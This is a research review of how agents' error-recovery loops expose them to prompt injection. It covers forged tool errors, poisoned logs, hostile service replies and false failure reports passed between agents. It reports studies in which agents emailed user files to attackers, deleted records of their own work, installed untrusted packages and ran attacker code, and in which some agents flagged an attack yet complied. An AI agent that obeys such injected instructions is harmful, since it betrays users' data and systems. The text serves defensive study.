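# Replanning and error recovery loops as a vulnerability in autonomous agents

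## How agents notice failure, revise a plan and try again

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps to complete a user's task. Steps often fail because a web page has moved, a login has expired or a program stops with an error. Most agents therefore work in a recovery loop, in which they notice a failure, diagnose it, revise the plan and try again. The loop keeps the first error from ending the task, but it also leads the agent to read a good deal of text it would otherwise never have seen, such as error messages, help pages, search results and its own criticism of the last attempt. An attacker may have written or shaped some of that text. Recovery can then bring an attacker's goal into a task, restore one that the agent had dropped, or carry it into every later attempt.

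Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that takes input from its surroundings, keeps state between turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its surroundings by calling tools or messaging other agents. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that opens a file or sends an email. The model writes the tool's name and the values to pass to it, ordinary software runs the function, and the result comes back into the model's input. The model's information about what each tool does comes from a written description, which is typically in the prompt before work begins.

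A plan is the steps the agent still intends to take, and may be a numbered list or a single sentence. An observation is what comes back from an action. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors and self-recovery in agents, counts screenshots, page content and tool responses as observations. The trajectory is the running record of plans, actions, observations and criticism in one task.

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, write the whole process as a chain:

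q → p₁ → [aₜ → oₜ → fₜ → cₜ → pₜ₊₁] → decision

Here q is the user's task, p₁ is the first plan, and t counts the rounds. In each round the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ. Some designs add a criticism fₜ, which is a judgement of the agent's progress. The updated context cₜ contains the task and every plan, action, observation and criticism so far. The model uses this context to write the revised plan pₜ₊₁. The bracketed steps repeat until the agent reaches a decision.

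Who writes each of these matters for security. The user writes q and the model writes p, a and often f, but the observation o comes from outside. The sequence c stores all of them, and the model uses the whole of c when it revises the plan, so a sentence from the first observation can still affect the fifth plan.

### Six designs for recovery

The designs below differ mainly in how they produce f and how much of c they keep. Their purpose was to help agents and models get more tasks right, and the scores quoted here measure only that. The scores are historical results from models of 2022 to 2024.

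Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model alternate between actions and "thoughts", which are pieces of text added to the context that change nothing outside it. The model uses thoughts to track progress, handle exceptions and adjust the plan. There is no separate judge, but if an observation looks wrong, the model may note it in its next thought. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, ReAct beat methods trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points. When the researchers labelled a sample of failed question-answering runs by hand, they attributed 47% to reasoning errors, a category that includes getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for ReAct's gains, attributing them to the close resemblance between the worked examples in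 the prompt and the test tasks. Other designs still built on the thought–action–observation cycle.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) makes criticism an explicit step. One model writes a draft, criticises it under a second prompt and rewrites it, for at most four rounds. All earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt. Across seven tasks the method gained about 20 percentage points on average, but on mathematics it gained almost nothing (GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%) because the model had trouble noticing its errors. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems was that everything looked good in 94% of instances. Gains rose above five points when an external source could tell the model that an answer was wrong.

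A model judges its own draft poorly when it has nothing else to read. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives the model outside evidence. The model checks an answer by querying a search engine or running code, and the tool's output goes directly into the critique. For web searches, the tool extracts up to 400 characters from the top-ranked page. On one set of ambiguous questions, ChatGPT reasoning step by step scored 64.3 on F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer. CRITIC raised this to 74.9, but only to 67.3 when the search tool was removed and the prompts were left unchanged. Most of the improvement therefore came from the retrieved text, and securing the design by keeping such text away from the judge would lose most of that gain.

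*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the trajectory, and a self-reflection model reads the trajectory and score and writes down what to do differently. The environment then resets and the actor tries again with this advice in its prompt. Memory usually holds one to three of these reflections. The evaluator can be a language model or a hand-written rule. In ALFWorld, a rule counted an attempt as failed if the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. Reflexion completed 130 of 134 tasks with this rule. A language-model evaluator interprets the responses rather than just comparing them, which opens it to additional attacks. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) builds Reflexion around a ReAct actor, keeps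 the limit of three reflections, and runs the evaluator after each action.

Tree search recovers by going back instead of writing advice. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), the agent tries several actions from a web page, and a value function scores each resulting state from 0 to 1. The value function is a prompted model that reads the task and the screenshots so far. The agent then returns to the most promising unexplored state and continues from there. When a score passes a threshold or the agent has examined 20 states, it stops searching and goes to the best state it found. On a benchmark of realistic web tasks, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%.

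The last design spreads the loop over several agents. In *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), an orchestrator agent assigns work to the other agents. It keeps a task ledger with known facts, facts to look up or derive, educated guesses, and the plan. In every round it checks whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress, and it decides which agent goes next and with what instruction. A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once the counter exceeds two, the orchestrator reflects on what went wrong, updates the ledger and revises the plan. All the agents clear their contexts, but the ledger is kept.

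| Design | Who judges failure | What the judge reads | What it may change | What survives into the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The acting model, in its thoughts | The task and the running record | The next action and the rest of the plan | The running record |
| Self-Refine | The same model under a feedback prompt | The task and its latest draft | The draft | All earlier drafts and feedback |
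| Reflexion | An evaluator: answer check, hand-written rule or language model | The trajectory | The score, which prompts a written reflection | Usually one to three reflections; the environment resets |
| CRITIC | The same model, after using a tool | The task, the answer and the tool's output | The answer | The latest answer and its critique |
| Tree search | A value function | The task and the observations so far | Which state the agent explores next | Scores, unexplored states and the best state found |
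| Orchestrator with task ledger | The orchestrator | The ledger and the agents' conversation | The next instruction; after a stall, the facts, guesses and plan | The revised ledger; the agents' contexts do not |

The original Self-Refine is the only design in the table whose judge uses no outside information. When Zang and colleagues adapted four of these designs as agents on GPT-5.1, they built Self-Refine as a ReAct loop with an added self-evaluation step, so the draft being judged was already based on tool results. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) sort criticism by its source (the model itself, an external evaluator, or a checking tool). They warn that malicious feedback can steer an agent toward harmful goals through any loop that trusts criticism without checking it.

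### Indirect prompt injection and what the attacker controls

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, the attack that most of this literature builds on. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, file or tool result, and waits for an ordinary user to send the agent to it. Greshake and colleagues described passive delivery, through public pages that a search would retrieve, and active delivery, by email. They also found that Bing's chat sidebar could act on instructions hidden from the person viewing the page.

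The attack works because a language model receives a user's request, a tool's description and a stranger's web page as one stream of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that such models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The model has to infer which parts of the text carry authority.

How much an attacker can do depends on what they control, and three levels of access recur in the experiments. An attacker with access to content writes something the agent reads, which becomes part of some oₜ. An attacker with access to a tool writes the tool's description, which the model sees before it makes p₁, and controls everything the tool returns, including error messages. An attacker with access to storage edits the agent's saved plan or memory, changing p or c directly rather than through an observation. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) similarly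 distinguishes poisoned content, a compromised skill or tool, and contaminated memory.

One level of access can give an attacker another. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document and cannot directly read or write the agent's memory. The document contains text designed to make the agent's memory-writing mechanism store a false entry, which gives the attacker something close to storage access.

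Success rates for attacks at different levels of access are not directly comparable, because each assumes an attacker who already has that access. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested two web agents running on GPT-4o. Without defences, injections through web pages and into the stored context both extracted private data more than 80% of the time. When the researchers added safety warnings to the prompt and marked retrieved content as data, attacks through web pages succeeded far less often, but edits to the stored context still succeeded in 46% of cases on one agent and up to 63% on the other. These rates alone do not show that stored plans are the weak spot, because anyone can put up a web page, whereas editing an agent's stored plan requires an exposed database, careless storage on the user's machine or a compromised browser extension. Patlan and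 colleagues call their attacker minimal because it cannot touch the user's request, the web pages or the agent's code, but that label does not reflect how hard it is to get access to the stored plan.

How often the same attack text succeeds depends on where it appears, and the effect of position differs between models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with identical text placed either in a tool's output or in that tool's description. The attack succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 54.9% for the output and 6.8% for the description. Text in the output never succeeded against GPT-5.4, but text in the description succeeded in 18% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of task. In 35 of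 the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was safer depended on where the text was placed.

The finding is limited because Sakib and colleagues tested one main family of attack text in two positions. The damage hidden by testing only tool outputs was also small for most models. The median was 1.4 percentage points, and the mean of 9.1 came largely from two models. Still, the experiment shows that an attack rate is not a fixed property of a model. An error message is a tool output, so a model's record against poisoned tool descriptions is a poor guide to how it will handle a poisoned error message.

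### Two measures

Most of the experiments report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their aim. The better ones add utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack fails. Debenedetti and colleagues define both for AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in mock office, Slack, travel and banking environments. They paired the tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. They score each case with ordinary code that inspects the environment afterwards, rather than with a language model, because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack a model acting as judge.

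For each case, let y be 1 if the attack succeeds and u be 1 if the agent completes the user's task, with each 0 otherwise. Attack success rate is the average of y, and utility under attack is the average of u × (1 − y). The two can add up to less than 100%, because an attack can fail in a case where the agent also fails to complete the user's task.

An agent's attack success rate and its score on ordinary tasks should be read together, because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a filter that cut the success of a standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, while the model's score on tasks with no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found a milder case. Under the default prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero, but it often put off financial actions that the user had left underspecified. The researchers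 switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act.

Definitions also differ between papers. *Render Before Reading* counts strict success, where the attacker's action goes through with the right details, separately from relaxed success, which includes botched attempts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds a measure that counts an attack as successful if any of several attempts works, which gives higher figures than a single attempt. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) counts "utility under attack" whenever the agent completes the user's task, whether or not the attack also succeeds.

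### The price file

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a supplier's new price file in a shared folder and email a summary to the user's manager. The file fails to open. With no attacker involved, the agent might recover as follows.

1. The prompt contains the task q and descriptions of the agent's tools for opening files, converting them and sending email. Outside text enters here for the first time, since whoever made the tools wrote the descriptions.
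2. The model writes p₁: open the file, pick out the price changes, write a summary, send it to the manager. Action a₁ opens the file.
3. The tool returns an error, o₁. It reports an unreadable format and quotes the file's name and a line from its header. This is the second entry point, and it has two authors: the tool's maker wrote the standard wording, and the supplier wrote the part that the tool copied from the file.
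4. The model writes a criticism, f₁: the file exists, the format is the problem, and the supplier may have explained it. Nothing new comes in from outside, though the criticism now restates part of the error in the model's own words.
5. The revised plan p₂ adds a step, reading a note that the supplier left in the folder. The note, o₂, explains that the file needs converting. This is the third entry point, and the supplier wrote all of it.
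6. Plan p₃ adds the conversion. The converter returns the readable prices as o₃, the fourth entry point.
7. The agent writes the summary and sends it. The mail tool's confirmation, o₄, is the fifth.

Working systems handle the third step similarly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that adds the raw error message to the conversation as a tool result. The software sorts errors into six types and adds advice specific to each, which worked substantially better than a general instruction to try again. After three failed attempts at the same error, the software lets the agent move on or ask the user for help. Some toolkits now include this pattern. For example, *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a "Reflect and Retry" plugin.

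If the file had opened at once, the agent would have read the supplier's words only in the price file. While recovering from the failure, it also read the quoted header and the note, just when it was looking for guidance on what to do next. The note changed the plan, as the user would have wanted. A plan fixed in advance would have prevented the note from influencing the agent, but it would also have ended the task at the third step unless it had provided for conversion. If the agent then saves a lesson for next month, such as that this supplier's notes are worth reading first, the supplier's influence continues after the task ends.

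In this example, a different person has each of the three levels of access. A dishonest supplier controls the content, which includes the file, its header and the note. A dishonest toolmaker controls the tool descriptions and the wording of the error. Someone who can edit the agent's saved session could rewrite p₂ without needing access to the folder. Suppose the attacker wants a copy of the summary sent to an outside address. If only the manager receives the summary, the case counts toward utility under attack. If the outside address receives it too, the attack has succeeded, even though the user sees a task completed as requested.

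## Error messages that carry an attacker's instructions

In the price-file example, the supplier's words first reached the agent in an error message, just after its plan had failed. This timing makes an error message a good carrier for an attacker's instructions, because the agent no longer has a working plan and reads the message to find out what to do. Instructions on a web page, by contrast, have to draw the agent away from a plan that is working.

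Legitimate error messages also often include instructions for developers, such as to install a missing package, renew a login or change a file's permissions. An agent that ignored all of them would recover from far fewer failures. Because such instructions are normal in error messages, an instruction to run a command stands out less there than it would in a hotel review.

The way tools connect to agents adds to the problem. Many agents now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for describing and calling tools. *VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) points out that MCP returns both successes and errors as unstructured text, with the same level of trust. Whoever runs a malicious tool can make it return an error at any time. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports that the same attack scenarios succeeded 7 to 15 percentage points more often when run through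 MCP, though that figure covers attacks in general, not only those that use error messages.

Error-path injection is indirect prompt injection delivered in an error message. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of it, called "false error", among its 12 attack types. The tool returns a fake error message saying that the agent must follow an instruction to get the result.

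### The VATS experiment

Patel and Pai studied error-path injection on its own. They set up a developer's assistant with tools for searching code, reading files, sending email, posting data to the web and logging in. The attacker controlled only the code-search tool, which returned an error with an instruction to email a list of the user's files to an outside address before retrying. The system prompt told the agent to use its judgement after a failure and allowed it to retry, try another approach or ask the user. It contained no warning about tool output, so the results apply to models with very little protection.

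The researchers began with one plainly worded message and changed one property at a time. They varied the type of error, the phrasing of the instruction, official-looking labels, the position of the instruction within the message, technical detail and urgency. For a seventh kind of change, a language model reworded the message but kept the other properties the same. The three most successful versions in each round became the starting points for the next. In total, the researchers tested each model on 39 or 40 messages.

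| Model | Complied, all error messages | Complied, starting error message | Complied, three successful results | Abandoned the user's task, all error messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 67% (26 of 39) | Yes | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 65% (26 of 40) | No | 2 of 3 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% (11 of 40) | Yes | 0 of 3 | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% (9 of 39) | No | 0 of 3 | 13% |

Over 80% of responses contained real tool calls, and models that complied typically called the email tool with the attacker's address.

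The percentages show that every model had some wording that worked, and that one round of changes was enough to find it. They do not estimate how often a typical malicious error would work, because the search for effective wording kept whatever succeeded and built on it. The last column shows that Qwen3-Coder abandoned the code search more often than it obeyed the attacker, so even a failed attack could leave the user's task unfinished.

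GPT-5.5 flagged about 20 messages as suspicious but obeyed about four of them anyway. Patel and Pai call this a "detect-but-comply" profile, in which noticing the attack does not stop it. Their figures support a weaker claim, because GPT-5.5 did not comply with the other 16 or so messages it flagged. It obeyed nine messages in total, about five of them without flagging them. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder never flagged a message they obeyed. A monitor that looked for expressions of suspicion would therefore have missed every successful attack on those two models and more than half of those on GPT-5.5.

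In the first round, placing the instruction in the middle of the message, between the description of the fault and some harmless text, was the only change that worked on all four models. Two of the error types worked on three models each, but not the same three. Adding an official-looking reference worked on GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder, and adding urgency worked only on GLM-5.1.

This ranking is fragile because it compares only one altered message per property and model. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the starting message but did not follow six of the nine altered versions reported for the first round, including some meant to be more persuasive. Small changes in wording could evidently make a successful attack fail, so a different starting message might have produced a different order.

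The same messages failed completely in two production coding tools, Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Both tools identified the instruction as an attempt to extract data. Patel and Pai attribute this result to the instruction files in the code repository and to the tools' requests for approval before sensitive commands. Another reason they give is that both tools could already search code without the attacker's tool, so the agent treated the error as a fault in a tool it didn't need and used its own search instead. They concede that the defence might have failed without that alternative. They also ran the production test only with the two models that had complied least in the main experiment.

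### Whether errors work better than ordinary results

Patel and Pai conclude that error-path injection triples the success rate of standard indirect prompt injection. For comparison, they put instructions into three messages that reported a successful search. Compliance across the four models averaged 16.7% with these messages and 50% with the starting error.

Those averages come from very few observations. The first covers 12 pairings of a model with a message, and the model complied in two of them. The second covers four pairings, and the model complied in two. The ratio would have been 1.5 instead of 3 if one more model had resisted the error, and 4.5 if one more had obeyed it. Qwen3-Coder showed the opposite effect, following the instruction in two of the three ordinary results but not in the error.

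The wording also differed, although Patel and Pai describe the instructions in the two conditions as identical. In the ordinary result they print, the agent is instructed to send the search results somewhere for indexing, while in the error it must send a list of files before it may retry. The error therefore gives the agent a reason to comply that the ordinary result lacks, and it is impossible to tell whether the error status or the better reason made the difference. The comparison behind the headline figure of 100% compliance is also uneven, because it sets the best of about 40 refined errors against three unrefined ordinary results.

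Patel and Pai argue that errors carry "implicit authority" and shift a model into corrective reasoning that bypasses its usual caution. They looked for this in the reasoning of GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 15 paired trials per model. GLM-5.1 treated the instruction as a required step in 53% of trials with a structured error and in none of the comparison trials. Gemini refused when it recognised the attack, and its reasoning did not mention safety when it complied.

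These traces are suggestive, but in two of the quoted comparison trials the message also reported an error, but in plain text. The contrast may therefore be between message formats rather than between failure and success. Patel and Pai call the existence of a separate corrective reasoning mode speculative, and say that testing it would require work on the models' internal processing.

A larger benchmark gives the opposite ranking. For *VIGIL* (2026), Lin, Zhou and colleagues built SIREN, a set of 959 attacks by a compromised tool provider, mainly to compare defences. They extended AgentDojo to 496 tools, many with overlapping functions, and added random failures so that agents had to recover from errors anyway. The attack arrives as an error in 150 cases, in a "return value" (the benchmark's term) in 272, and in a tool description in the rest.

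Against undefended ReAct agents, the error cases succeeded 67.3% of the time on Qwen3-max and 48.7% on Gemini-2.5-pro. The return-value cases succeeded more often, at 75.4% and 56.6%. If errors had a large advantage of their own, as the VATS result implies, it should have been visible here. However, with 150 error cases and 272 return-value cases, chance could explain the eight-point gap on either model taken alone.

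SIREN's categories do not separate failures from successes, and in practice much of the comparison is between two kinds of forged failure. In the worked example of a return-value attack, the agent checks a bank balance and receives a report of a system crash, with an emergency payment as the remedy. Another return-value example reports that the system is locked. A third, shorter one begins by announcing success, so the category seems to mix failures and successes.

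The attacks also call for different actions. In the error example, a user asks the agent to read a bill and pay it. The tool that reads the file reports a restriction, and the agent then makes a payment using the attacker's account and amount. The user had already asked for a payment, so the attack changes only its details. The return-value attacks tell the agent to drop the user's request and do something else. These differences are unrelated to whether the tool labels its output an error, but they could raise or lower success rates.

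SIREN is more informative about how serious the problem is. In the error cases, undefended agents' utility under attack was only 13.3% on Qwen3-max and 8.7% on Gemini-2.5-pro, compared with 79.6% and 65.3% of tasks completed without attacks. Lin and colleagues also ran 949 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker controlled only content such as emails, and these attacks succeeded 38.9% and 16.7% of the time. Attacks through error messages succeeded much more often, but the attacker in those cases had access to a tool and not just to content.

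The best evidence about timing comes from *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that kept the attack text identical to the byte and changed only where the agent found it. The text appeared in a project document about debugging, in an existing log connected with the current failure, or as a diagnosis that a service returned when the agent's own request failed. The task always told the agent to look where the text was, so the agent read it in all three conditions.

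| Where the agent found the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Existing log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Response to the agent's own failed request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure covers 45 trials, 15 for each of three attacks, and the order is the same on both models. The comparison is much better controlled than the one in VATS, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. The same text is far more dangerous in a response to an agent's failed action than in a document.

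It is still unclear whether calling the message an error contributes to the effect. Fu and colleagues wrote the text as a diagnosis of a failure with a repair step attached. Such text makes sense as the reply to a failed request but looks out of place in a project document, which may explain part of the effect. They did not test a live response that reported success, and an attacker might do equally well with one that described one more step needed to finish the job.

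Settling this would require a test in which the same tool returns the same instruction, once as a failure and once as a success, with an equally good reason to obey it each time. The test would need many different instructions, with equal effort spent refining both versions. If error status matters, developers could concentrate on filtering errors. But if the instruction's place in the immediate reply to an action matters instead, filtering errors would not be enough, because an attacker who owns the tool can put the instruction in a reply that reports success.

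### Errors from someone else's software

The placement test was part of a larger experiment on software projects that several teams share. One team may run a service while another team's coding agent writes the program that uses it. The service can legitimately report that a request was invalid, but it should have no control over the other team's passwords or files. An agent that follows the service's repair advice can give it that control.

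Fu and colleagues built the same to-do application in four programming languages and asked agents to fix a failing test. The attacker controlled the application's backend, which stores the data and answers requests. The backend behaved normally until a chosen request failed, then returned an error with a false explanation and a harmful repair step. The ten attacks included sending a password-like key to the attacker, installing an untrusted package and deleting records of the agent's work. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the action, and they used fake credentials throughout.

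The attacks succeeded in 94.8% of 3,000 trials across five models. The success rate was lowest against GPT-5.4-mini, at 86.3%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 99.0%. The programming language made hardly any difference. All the trials used one small application and a simple research agent without the protections of a commercial product.

The attacks also worked in commercial coding tools, in contrast to the zero success rates in VATS. They succeeded in 61.3% of trials on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same two models complied in 84.7% and 98.0% of comparable trials on the research agent.

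Several differences could explain why Codex resisted every attack in one study and fewer than half in the other. Patel and Pai used GPT-5.5, a stronger model than GPT-5.4-mini. Their agent could ignore the broken tool and search another way, but an agent that has to repair a connection to a particular service has no substitute for it. Their attack also required the agent to email an unknown address, which is conspicuous in a code search. Fu and colleagues ran both products with settings that let the agent use the command line, the project's files and the local network without human approval. The zeros in VATS therefore cover only one attack in one setup, and do not show that production tools have solved the problem.

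The results for individual attacks support this reading. On both products, the agent always deleted its work records and gave away the machine's network address, but it never changed file permissions to an unsafe setting or added the attacker's login key. When the researchers described those last two actions in general repair language, without the explicit commands, the success rate rose from zero to between 33% and 47%. At least part of the original resistance was to suspicious wording, since the agents sometimes took the same actions when the request looked routine.

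An attacker who controls a live service can also adapt the response each time the agent retries, whereas a planted web page carries one fixed message. In one test, each error depended on what the agent had already done, and the attack moved over three stages from collecting network details to stealing a credential. All three models tested completed every stage in all 15 trials.

This is hard to fix because real errors require many of the same actions as forged ones, so the two can't be distinguished by a rule about actions alone. When Fu and colleagues warned agents that tool output and test failures might contain unsafe instructions, attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% on GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed policy banning particular kinds of action cut those rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of matched legitimate requests,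 such as installing a package that the project needed.

Attackers can also forge the bug report that starts a coding job. Fu and colleagues list several such studies, including IssueTrojanBench, which plants instructions in reported issues, and AWI and GitInject, which use issues or proposed code changes to reach automated workflows. In these attacks, as with the project document, the text is in place before the agent begins. But the low rates for that document offer little reassurance here, because an agent assigned to fix an issue has to take the issue as its task.

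### Forged logs in automated repair

The attackers described so far owned a tool or a service. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) showed that an outsider with no special access can get instructions into an error record. They studied AIOps agents, which diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. These agents read telemetry, which consists of logs, performance measurements and records of how requests moved through a system.

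The attack works because applications usually record what caused an error. A server may log the address someone typed when they request a page that does not exist, or the name they entered when they try to follow a user who does not exist. An attacker can put instructions in the address or the name, and the application will copy them into its own logs. The agent then finds the attacker's text in a record that its own system produced, much as the price-file agent found the supplier's header in the tool's error.

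Pasquini and colleagues automated this with software that explores an application's public pages and sends malformed requests with the attack text in every field it can alter. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the text. The surge in errors also triggers an alert, which starts the repair agent. The attacker causes the incident and supplies the false explanation for it using only the public website.

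The text gives a believable cause for the errors and a matching repair that would leave the system open to attack, without telling the agent to abandon its task. The three repairs tested were adding a malicious source of software, going back to a version with known security flaws, and weakening a security setting. Because the agent's job is to find a cause and a repair, the attack looks like a finished answer.

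The researchers ran 180 trials, testing two agent designs on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with three applications. They counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone carried it out. On average, 90% of attacks succeeded, with rates of 96% on GPT-4o and 84% on GPT-4.1. Both models are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. Another language model judged whether the proposed repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand.

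Ten standard injection texts delivered the same way never worked, even in the setting that had been easiest for the attacker. In about 54% of those runs the agent identified the text as malicious, and in most of the rest it ignored the text. Attacks through this channel therefore succeeded either almost always or never, depending on whether the text looked like a diagnosis. This is further reason to doubt that appearing in an error record is enough to make an agent trust a text.

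Agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which was not in the attack text, and added it to its proposal. An engineer reviewing the proposal would have seen correct private details alongside the attacker's repair, and might have trusted the repair more as a result.

The attack was weakest on a hotel-booking application, where it succeeded 82% of the time. Outsiders could influence only the web addresses recorded in the logs, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the text. This suggests replacing outsiders' text before the agent reads it, a defence that suits logs unusually well because developers know the log format in advance and a repair agent seldom needs a visitor's exact words. Pasquini and colleagues used their attack software to find every field that outsiders could fill, and replaced the contents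 with neutral labels. None of the attacks succeeded after that, and the agents performed no worse on ordinary repairs.

The defence depends on finding every such field beforehand, and it does not protect against a malicious tool that writes its own errors. It also suits some errors better than others. In the price-file example, software could safely have replaced the header quoted in the error with a label, but not the supplier's note, because the agent needed the note's contents to recover.

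A more general approach is to label each piece of text with its source, but the label must come from somewhere the attacker cannot write. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which one planted line of false source information defeated a simple check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was for the surrounding software to match each tool result to the call that produced it and ignore any claims about origin inside the text.

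Removing or labelling instructions would not protect an agent from false reports that contain none. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a coding agent chooses software libraries based on their past success. An attacker reports false failures for secure libraries and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent begins to recommend the malicious library. Each report could look like an ordinary error, so detecting the attack would require checking whether the reported failures had happened or noticing that most of the reports came from one source.

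## False error reports passed between agents

In the cases described so far, the same agent read the false error and acted on it. Many systems divide those jobs among several agents that separately open files, browse the web and run code under an orchestrator. The agent that can do damage may then never see the outsider's text in its original setting. It gets an instruction based on another agent's account of what went wrong.

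### How a status report decides who acts next

The orchestrator sends an instruction to a sub-agent, which works under its direction, and gets a reply. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of information in such replies. Data is the content itself, such as the text of a file. Metadata describes how the work is going, and includes status reports, error messages and progress updates. The orchestrator depends on metadata to choose the next agent. If the sub-agent reports success, the orchestrator moves on. If it reports failure, the orchestrator may repeat the step, give it to a different agent or rewrite the plan.

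A sub-agent returns both a file's contents and its own reports about the file as text, so the contents can be mistaken for a report. Suppose a team of agents handles a supplier's price file, and the supplier has filled it with a fake error saying that the file is protected and must be run as a program. The file agent opens the file without difficulty, mistakes the text for a real error, and reports that it could not read the file and that someone must run it. The file agent has no tool for running programs, so it could do little harm alone. But the orchestrator now has a report from its own file agent that describes a problem and a way to solve it, and it passes the file to the agent that runs code.

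In computer security, the file agent is known as a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone else leads into misusing its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. The supplier has no authority over the orchestrator, but the file agent has some influence because the orchestrator acts on its reports, and the supplier uses that influence by writing a file. Triedman and colleagues describe this as laundering, since the attacker's request ends up looking like a trusted agent's report.

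They call the attack control-flow hijacking. Control flow is the sequence of actions in a run, in which each agent's output helps determine what happens next. In their definition, the attack is a document d′ that changes the rest of the sequence once an agent has read it:

A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ(d′) → actions the attacker specified

### The 2025 experiments

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source toolkits for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They used four models of the time, though Crew AI worked only with the two from OpenAI. None of the agents was malicious, and the attacker controlled only a file or a web page. The user asked only what the file or page contained. The false errors imitated a Python error, a blocked web page or a generic refusal of access. The researchers tried each of these three formats with two wordings of the user's request, ten times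 per combination, so a full cell in the table below covers 60 trials.

The web attack on AutoGen and MetaGPT used two false errors in a row. The first was a message on the page that access was blocked, with instructions for the agent to report this to the orchestrator and have other agents download a key. The downloaded file then produced a second false error, a message that the file had to be run before anyone could read it. Running the file would have given an outsider control of the computer's command line. On Crew AI, the agents downloaded a program and ran it directly. To count successes safely, the researchers altered the code-running agent to stop and leave a marker instead of running the attacker's code.

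| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean of the cells | Average in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with task ledger (Magentic-One) | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% | 58% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% | 64% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% | 58% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – | 53% | 53% |
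| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% | 45% |

The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for this attack, compared with 0% to 1% for three earlier injection texts. Four of the five averages do not match the table cells they summarize. For AutoGen, the averages for web pages and local files appear to be swapped, because each matches the other's cells. Averaging the cells gives 49% to 77%, so the printed averages make the attack look weaker than it was.

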